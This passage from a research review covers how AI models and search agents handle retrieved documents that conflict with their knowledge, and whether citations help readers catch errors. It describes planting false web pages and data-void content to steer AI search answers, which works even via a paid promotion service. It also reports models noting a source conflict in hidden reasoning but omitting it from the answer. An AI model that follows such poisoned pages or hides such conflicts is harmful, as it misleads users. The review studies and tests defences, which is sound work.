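| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, models given a wrong passage dropped their own right answers over 60% of the time, but only the two GPT models did so that often. When the passage was right, the models kept their own wrong answers only 4–7% of the time.

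The further the altered value was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to adopt it. From memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg; the correct figure was 30 mg. It switched to 30 mg or 45 mg when the passage gave those figures, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. This is sensible, but it means models tend to reject errors a reader would probably notice anyway and accept less obvious ones, such as a dose that is 50% too high. Models were also less likely to follow the passage when they had assigned their own answer a high probability.

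How far a model should lean towards its documents depends on how reliable they are. If the model and the document disagree and exactly one of them is right, then:

correct answers per 100 conflicts = 100 × (p × r + (1 − p) × k)

Here p is the share of conflicts in which the document is right, r is how often the model adopts a right document, and k is how often it keeps its own right answer. A model that always followed the document would score 100 × p. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus would score higher than that only if documents were right in fewer than about 86% of conflicts, and GPT-4o only if they were right in fewer than about 77%. With a well-kept staff handbook, a model that always followed the text might do better than one that used its judgement.

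Researchers disagree about whether a model should be rewarded for following a retrieved document that is false. *FIDES* (2026) tries to make models follow their documents more closely. In one of its test cases, an edited passage replaces Winston Churchill with Sir Anthony Eden, and Eden is the "context-faithful" answer. *ClashEval* would count that answer as an error.

### Newer models and silent agreement

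All of those models are now old. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They looked at which side each model took in a conflict and whether it told the user about the conflict. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably answer from memory, then had a language model write a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer to each.

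In the multiple-choice version, the models chose the document's wrong answer more than half the time. They did so less often on an older set of questions whose documents made openly absurd claims. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many products hide, than in their final answers.

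Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. That doesn't show that mentioning it helps, since rejecting the document could itself lead a model to mention the conflict. Some responses, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, mentioned the conflict and then gave the document's answer anyway.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the error more often than the others, while Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. As in *ClashEval*, the models missed subtle errors most often. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones.

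An agent that searches many times has more chances to discover that a page is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 research tasks. For each task, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the pages the agent could search. They tried two open-source research agents, each with three models.

No report endorsed the false conclusion when there was no planted document, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding up to four more planted documents raised the share only to 58–61%. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents directly, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

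The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Further research apparently keeps about half of the false conclusions out of the report.

The agents' models could spot these falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five also ran the agents, and when writing reports they often relied on documents they had rejected when checking was their only task. The researchers placed the documents where the agents would search, so the experiment doesn't test how hard it is to get a planted page into search results on the live web.

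### When good evidence fails to correct a mistake

In the opposite case, the model starts out wrong and the document is right. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested open models on BrowseComp-Plus questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Given passages containing the right answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss corrected themselves about 94–97% of the time, and Nemotron 73%.

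A wrong answer earlier in the conversation made correction harder for some models. When the conversation already contained a confident mistake by the model itself, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, while the other three models lost at most two. When the user insisted on the mistake, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. In that case, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

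Most of the problems arose earlier, when the models had to find the evidence themselves. The table covers two agents, each tested on 25 or 26 questions with no wrong answer in the conversation.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Search results included the right page | 44% | 42% |
| Agent opened a page that settled the question | 24% | 19% |
| Agent opened such a page when the right one came first in the results | 40% | 38% |
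| Agent answered correctly when it received the key passage at the start | 92% | 46% |

Even when the right page was at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page that settled the question less than half the time. They saw a title and a short preview, which evidently didn't look promising enough. In 19 of 51 runs, counting those with a wrong answer in the conversation, Nemotron received the key passage at the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer.

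Giving the agents more results therefore helped less than one might expect. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, increasing the results per search from five to 20 raised the share of right pages found by 8.6 percentage points but changed accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Together with *ClashEval*, this suggests that models seldom keep a wrong answer after reading good evidence against it. But BrowseComp-Plus questions are obscure, so the models probably had low confidence in their original guesses. They might abandon a mistake less readily when their confidence in it is high.

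### What makes a page convincing to a model

If models defer to what they read, much depends on which of several conflicting pages they follow. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that disagreed about yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests that it won:

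win rate = contests in which the model took the paragraph's side / all contests it entered

Relevance mattered most, and making a paragraph's connection to the question more obvious raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or made the paragraph slightly less convincing. People consider such things when they judge credibility, so the models responded to different features than human readers do. Relevance, like a search score, is also a poor guide to truth, because a false paragraph can be as relevant as a true one.

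The models didn't see web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they treat a source's reputation. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing this by attributing their false documents to institutions with different levels of authority and writing them in different styles. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| False document | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
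|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a scientific paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Written as a blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

So these newer systems do respond to signs of authority, as did the models that deferred to a lookup tool in Shapira and colleagues' study. Gemini's drop from 46% to 8% for low-authority institutions is particularly large. Responding this way is usually reasonable, because a scientific paper deserves more trust than a social media post. But every document in this test was false, and its author had made up the signs of authority.

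In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models used unreliable evidence to reach their answers without expressing less confidence to reflect its unreliability.

### Invented topics on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether false material reaches real AI products. They published articles on ordinary public websites about a made-up concept, a made-up product, and a stance on an existing debate. Each article contained details that appeared nowhere else. They then questioned ten Chinese and English AI search tools every day for a week.

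| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later responses with a citation | Later responses repeating a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited an article, from the day each first did so. Across all tools and topics for the whole week, 17.5% of responses cited an article and 7.5% repeated one of its details.

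The success attracted more attention than the failures, although Southern (2026) reported both in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, for Search Engine Journal. All four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google, Grok and Perplexity) cited the invented concept. Only Perplexity cited either of the other topics, and it never repeated their distinctive details. Existing pages may have crowded out the planted ones, but the topics also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause.

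Ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, spread more easily. At least one tool picked up nine of them, and 28.8% of all responses repeated a planted detail. The researchers deleted the articles from the main test after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them four days later.

A data void is a subject on which little or no reliable information exists. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues identified or created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the responses that used its content included a warning, so about 22% of all responses passed on planted material without one. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

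Data voids may also explain why some real propaganda appears in chatbot answers. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others that linked the appearance of Kremlin-aligned disinformation sites in these answers to a lack of other sources, rather than to the volume of propaganda online. If that is right, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects might do more good than trying to remove every false one.

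Companies already sell visibility in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within half an hour. Within an hour of the last post, the Chinese search tool Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase can't show how often such services work, and many of their customers presumably promote real products.

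Chatbots can present false material as true even when the source is labeled as fake. Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher, posted papers about an invented eye condition, bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the methods section includes a statement that the whole paper is made up. NDTV reported that chatbots still presented the condition as real, and changed their answers after the experiment became public. The chatbots may have learned about it in training rather than from a search. Some scientists also cited the papers, apparently without having read them, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

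AI search products responded differently to another parody. According to The Decoder, Google's AI Overview presented "Kyloren syndrome", a joke from a spoof paper, as medical fact. Perplexity didn't cite the paper, and ChatGPT's search correctly described it as satire.

### Whether repeating a planted page is dishonest

When a model repeats a planted page and cites it correctly, its answer is accurate about where the claim came from but may still mislead the reader about how strong the evidence is.

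Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent asking whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child, when the only pages about it come from someone promoting it. A model could honestly report what those pages claim and add that no independent source mentions the product. If it instead called Ulvexa safe and linked to the pages, its answer would pass a check of whether the citations support the claims, but would express more confidence than the evidence warrants. The model might be unable to detect that the pages were fake, but it could detect how few there were. The parent might have noticed that too on an ordinary results page, but a written summary hides it, which is one way retrieval can make a false claim more persuasive.

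If the promoter had planted many pages that looked independent, a confident answer would be easier to excuse as an honest mistake.

Luo and colleagues observed the clearest failure of honesty, in which a model notes a conflict while reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, so the reader never learns that there was a reason for doubt. Silently rejecting a document has the same fault, even when the model is right to reject it, because the reader doesn't find out that a source disagrees.

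### Defences

One defence is to give more weight to reliable sources, but the system has to judge reliability by something that is hard to fake. An institution's name and the format of a scientific paper are easy to copy. A website's reputation is harder to copy, but it may be a poor guide to the reliability of a particular page. Liu and colleagues tried 22 publishing platforms tied to sites that AI search tools often cite, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account. If a tool gives every page on such a site the same weight, anyone who can open an account can publish text that the tool will treat as reliable.

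Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer and giving less weight to very recent user posts. They haven't tested either idea, and both have drawbacks. Some narrow questions have only one good source, and the first accurate report of an event is also very recent.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences, using one of their open-source agents with each of the three models. One was an instruction to treat claims as unverified until a primary or independent source confirmed them. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

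| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but for one model, combining them worked less well than using either alone. The second agent searched the same pool of pages, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation. In a data void, there may be no independent source, and the system can then only warn the reader or abstain.

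Checking a document against the model's memory works in some cases. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by using the probability the model assigned to its answers. But this check doesn't help with an invented concept or last night's news, because the model has no memory of either.

When a retrieved passage contradicts what the model recalls, reporting the disagreement seems the most honest option, because the model doesn't have to identify the right answer. In one case, GPT-4o recalled a maximum dose of 20 mg and the altered passage gave 45 mg, and both were wrong. Either figure alone would have misled the reader, but seeing both would have given them a reason to look up the dose.

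Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct. If most documents are correct, these false alarms can outnumber the correct warnings. Suppose 1% of documents are false, and a model flags a third of those and 3% of the correct ones. About nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms, and readers might learn to ignore them. Luo and colleagues did not give the models standing instructions about conflicts, so it is unclear how much developers could improve these results with a better prompt.

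## Do citations help readers catch errors?

Citations can help readers reject wrong answers when the cited pages are accurate. The benefit is modest, because most people don't open the pages, and many who do still accept the wrong answer. Citations also raise the trust people report in an answer, and readers seldom notice when a link is broken or irrelevant.

### Trust in answers with and without links

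The largest experiment on trust is Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Everyone read the same text, but some people also saw links to sources or coloured highlighting for uncertainty. Another group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a notice that AI had not written it. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

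Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points, a small effect. Another group saw, with each answer, a made-up percentage of users who had found such answers helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when that percentage was low than when it was high. People also trusted the AI answers 0.04 points less than the same text presented as ordinary search results.

The main analysis makes these results look more certain than they are, because it treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a check that avoids this problem, in which they randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times and counted how often the gap was as large as the real one. This happened 3% of the time for links and 27% for AI against ordinary search. The lower trust in AI search could therefore easily be due to chance, but people were also less willing to share the AI answers with a friend,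 and that result held up better.

For seven of the nine queries, some participants saw an answer in which Li and Aral had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li and Aral conclude that links create a "veneer of rigor" whether or not they are valid. That fairly describes how little attention people paid to the links. But the text of the answer stayed the same, so a bad link didn't make the answer less accurate. The experiment didn't test whether links make people trust false answers more than true ones.

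In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT answered without documents. For two of the three groups, software then searched Google for pages matching the answer and attached one or five of them as citations. Some participants saw only irrelevant citations. The citations could not have shaped the answers, so any effect on trust came from displaying them.

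Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions, and their trust was 0.27 points lower than with valid citations. Random citations would therefore have raised trust about a third as much as valid ones.

However, it is hard to see how participants could have told random citations from valid ones. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and people saw a web address only if they hovered over one, which they did for 9.8% of cited answers. For such rare checks to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to cut the rating by nearly 3 points, but answers with random citations that people had checked still averaged 7.55. Seeing an irrelevant address didn't lower trust in later answers either. Much of the gap between random and valid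 citations may reflect differences between the people in the two groups, especially as this analysis also treats ratings from the same person as independent.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a philosophical account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. The experiment can't show whether checking lowered people's trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

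### Decisions about right and wrong answers

Higher trust is good when an answer is right and bad when it is wrong, so trust ratings can't show whether citations help people catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) instead measured what people decided. In the study, 308 people received difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered each question, correctly half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants then gave their own answers.

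The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta. Discernment is the first percentage minus the second.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones, so the changes in discernment matter more than its level. Adding sources to a bare answer improved discernment by 16.2 points, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and adding sources to an explained answer improved discernment by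 only 7.6 points. Explanations without sources made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

These results seem to contradict the studies of trust, but the ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment help explain why. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet they accepted the wrong answer 10 percentage points less often. Researchers who collected only ratings might have concluded that sources made the wrong answers more convincing.

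The links also differed. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all of them were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A participant who opened one could often discover that Theta was wrong. Participants couldn't use Li and Aral's broken links this way, and several of that study's queries were about policy disputes that a single page can't settle. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links probably wouldn't reduce overreliance and might make it worse.

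Kim and colleagues' experiment is a good guide to errors in which the chatbot contradicts an accurate source. Audits of citation support show that many errors in real products are of this kind. But in the cases that Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence, the answer matches its source, so a reader who opened the link would find the same mistake there. The same is true when an answer repeats a false claim from a planted page. Kim and colleagues did not test wrong answers that matched their sources, and checking the sources of such answers could easily increase overreliance.

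### How often people check

Most people don't open the sources. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, participants used nine AI systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. Nobody told them to look at the references. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where they moved the mouse over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. The study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates, so the exact figures mean little, but larger studies, including He and Liu's, have found much the same. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

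People may check sources more when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues first observed 16 people using ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and these participants clicked on sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One participant thought a citation showed where the answer came from, saying it implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Citations that a system adds after writing the answer would mislead a reader who thinks this way.

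Participants in the online experiment also didn't check sources more often when the answer was wrong. They clicked on a source for 25% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones. Clicking was associated with better decisions. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of those who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who saw sources but didn't click and 19.5% of those who had no sources. But 63% of people who had opened an accurate page still accepted the wrong answer. They may have opened only one of the three sources or missed the relevant passage. If everyone had clicked and done as well as those who chose to, acceptance of wrong answers would have fallen only from about 73% to 63%.

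In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants check a chatbot's answers in any way they liked. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot was right about three questions and wrong about three. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot said either bottlenose dolphins, which was correct, or Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google, or use any other site, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

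People still relied on wrong answers despite having all these ways to check them. After adjusting for other factors, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Whether people checked depended almost entirely on the person. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 people never visited one. People were no more likely to visit such pages when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

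Very few people followed the chatbot's links to check its answers, and those links made up only 1% of the pages visited outside AI tools. Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict accuracy, although consulting other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so this isn't strong evidence against web search. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the most common misleading ones in search results, so someone who searched could easily find the same mistake. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

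The chatbot's tone may matter too. Half of the participants used a version that added emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!", and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high. The tone's effect on accuracy was too small to detect, and the researchers tested many other factors, so this finding needs repeating.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

If people won't follow links, a system could show them the evidence directly. In a 2023 experiment, Si and colleagues compared people who checked claims by reading Wikipedia passages with people who read ChatGPT's explanations. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall as those who read the passages, but less accurate when the explanation was wrong. The study had only 16 people in each condition.

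In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) combined evidence and explanations on one page. They showed 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was wrong half the time. Participants could open two documents from the page, each with one click. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

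Far more people looked at the evidence than in the studies with links. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a difference (discernment) of 37.7 percentage points.

That is much higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the difference doesn't measure the benefit of putting evidence on the page. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants could avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research. The questions also differed greatly in difficulty, and everyone in the fact-checking study had access to the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. The task may also have raised the rate of reading, since people who have agreed to check facts are more likely to read evidence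 than people who just want an answer. Making documents easy to open probably increases checking, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

A more ambitious design would put an exact quotation from the source beside each claim, much as GopherCite did with its short answers. None of the experiments described here tested this design directly, but Warren and colleagues used explanations that were fairly similar to it. One kind explained the AI's verdict and the other explained its level of certainty, and both drew on short passages from the documents. In the windmill example, the explanation quotes one document as saying that a good site could recover the energy "in three years or less".

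| Explanation | Opened every document | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

People who saw passages from the documents were much less likely to open every document, but they made about equally good decisions as people who didn't see passages. The passages apparently saved effort without doing detectable harm, even when the system used them to support a wrong verdict. However, each group had only about 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

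Exact quotations should help most when a model misreports its source, as an AI Overview did with the page on Artemis II. A reader who saw the page's words beside the claim could notice the mismatch without having to open the page and find the right paragraph. Software can also check that the quoted words are on the page, which is much easier than judging whether the page supports a claim.

A quotation from a cited page can't show that the page is wrong, and the system chooses which words to quote. A passage taken out of context could be more persuasive than a bare link, and readers who don't open the page won't see any sentence that qualifies it. Warren and colleagues also worry about cherry-picked evidence. In their study, which removed the names of the sources, some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, which a misleading page can easily include.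 A useful experiment would give people the same right and wrong answers with either links alone or quotations, include some quotations that misrepresent the page, and count how many right and wrong answers people accept.

Another option is to leave out the explanation and show only an answer and its sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but people also accepted fewer right ones. If q is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, the participants' accuracy would be:

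with sources only: 73.4% × q + 31.8% × (1 − q)

with sources and an explanation: 79.9% × q + 23.1% × (1 − q)

People do equally well with and without explanations when the chatbot is right about 57% of the time. Above that, they do better with explanations. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, removing explanations would prevent about one false belief per 100 questions but lose about six correct answers. That would be worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

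Explanations can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight such contradictions, which seems promising because readers wouldn't need to open any sources.

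### Warnings about uncertainty

Since people don't check more when an answer is wrong, a system could tell them which claims to doubt. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting statements in green if Google had found similar content online, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Overall, highlighting reduced trust by 0.16 points, more than links had increased it. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer because of the highlighting, so the warnings don't seem to have made them read more closely.

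Li and Aral report that highlighting reduced trust even when it showed high confidence (green) as well as low (orange). Their figures suggest that the orange-only version caused most of the drop, since trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone reduced trust by about 0.33 points and the combination hardly changed it. No version used only green, so the experiment can't show how people respond to high confidence by itself.

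Lower trust may be appropriate here. Li and Aral used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence online, and a careful reader should trust those less. Developers may still be reluctant to add a feature that makes their product seem less trustworthy, even if it improves readers' judgement. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to measure whether trust falls more for wrong claims than for right ones.

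Numerical scores affect decisions too. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, an AI system showed its certainty as a percentage. People used its verdict 62.6% of the time when the score was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had made high certainty equally common for right and wrong verdicts, so people were responding to a number that carried no information about accuracy. However, the high and low scores came with different claims, which may explain part of the gap. Explaining the uncertainty in words did not lead to better decisions than giving the number alone, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

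Suppose that a low score reduces acceptance by the same 16 points whether the answer is right or wrong. Then:

gain in discernment = 16 points × (share of wrong answers with a low score − share of right answers with a low score)

If 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones got low scores, discernment would improve by nearly 10 points, a larger gain than Kim and colleagues found from adding sources to an explained answer. But the benefit depends on the model scoring right and wrong answers differently. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers high scores. Showing people those scores unadjusted would barely improve discernment and could make them more willing to accept the wrong answers.
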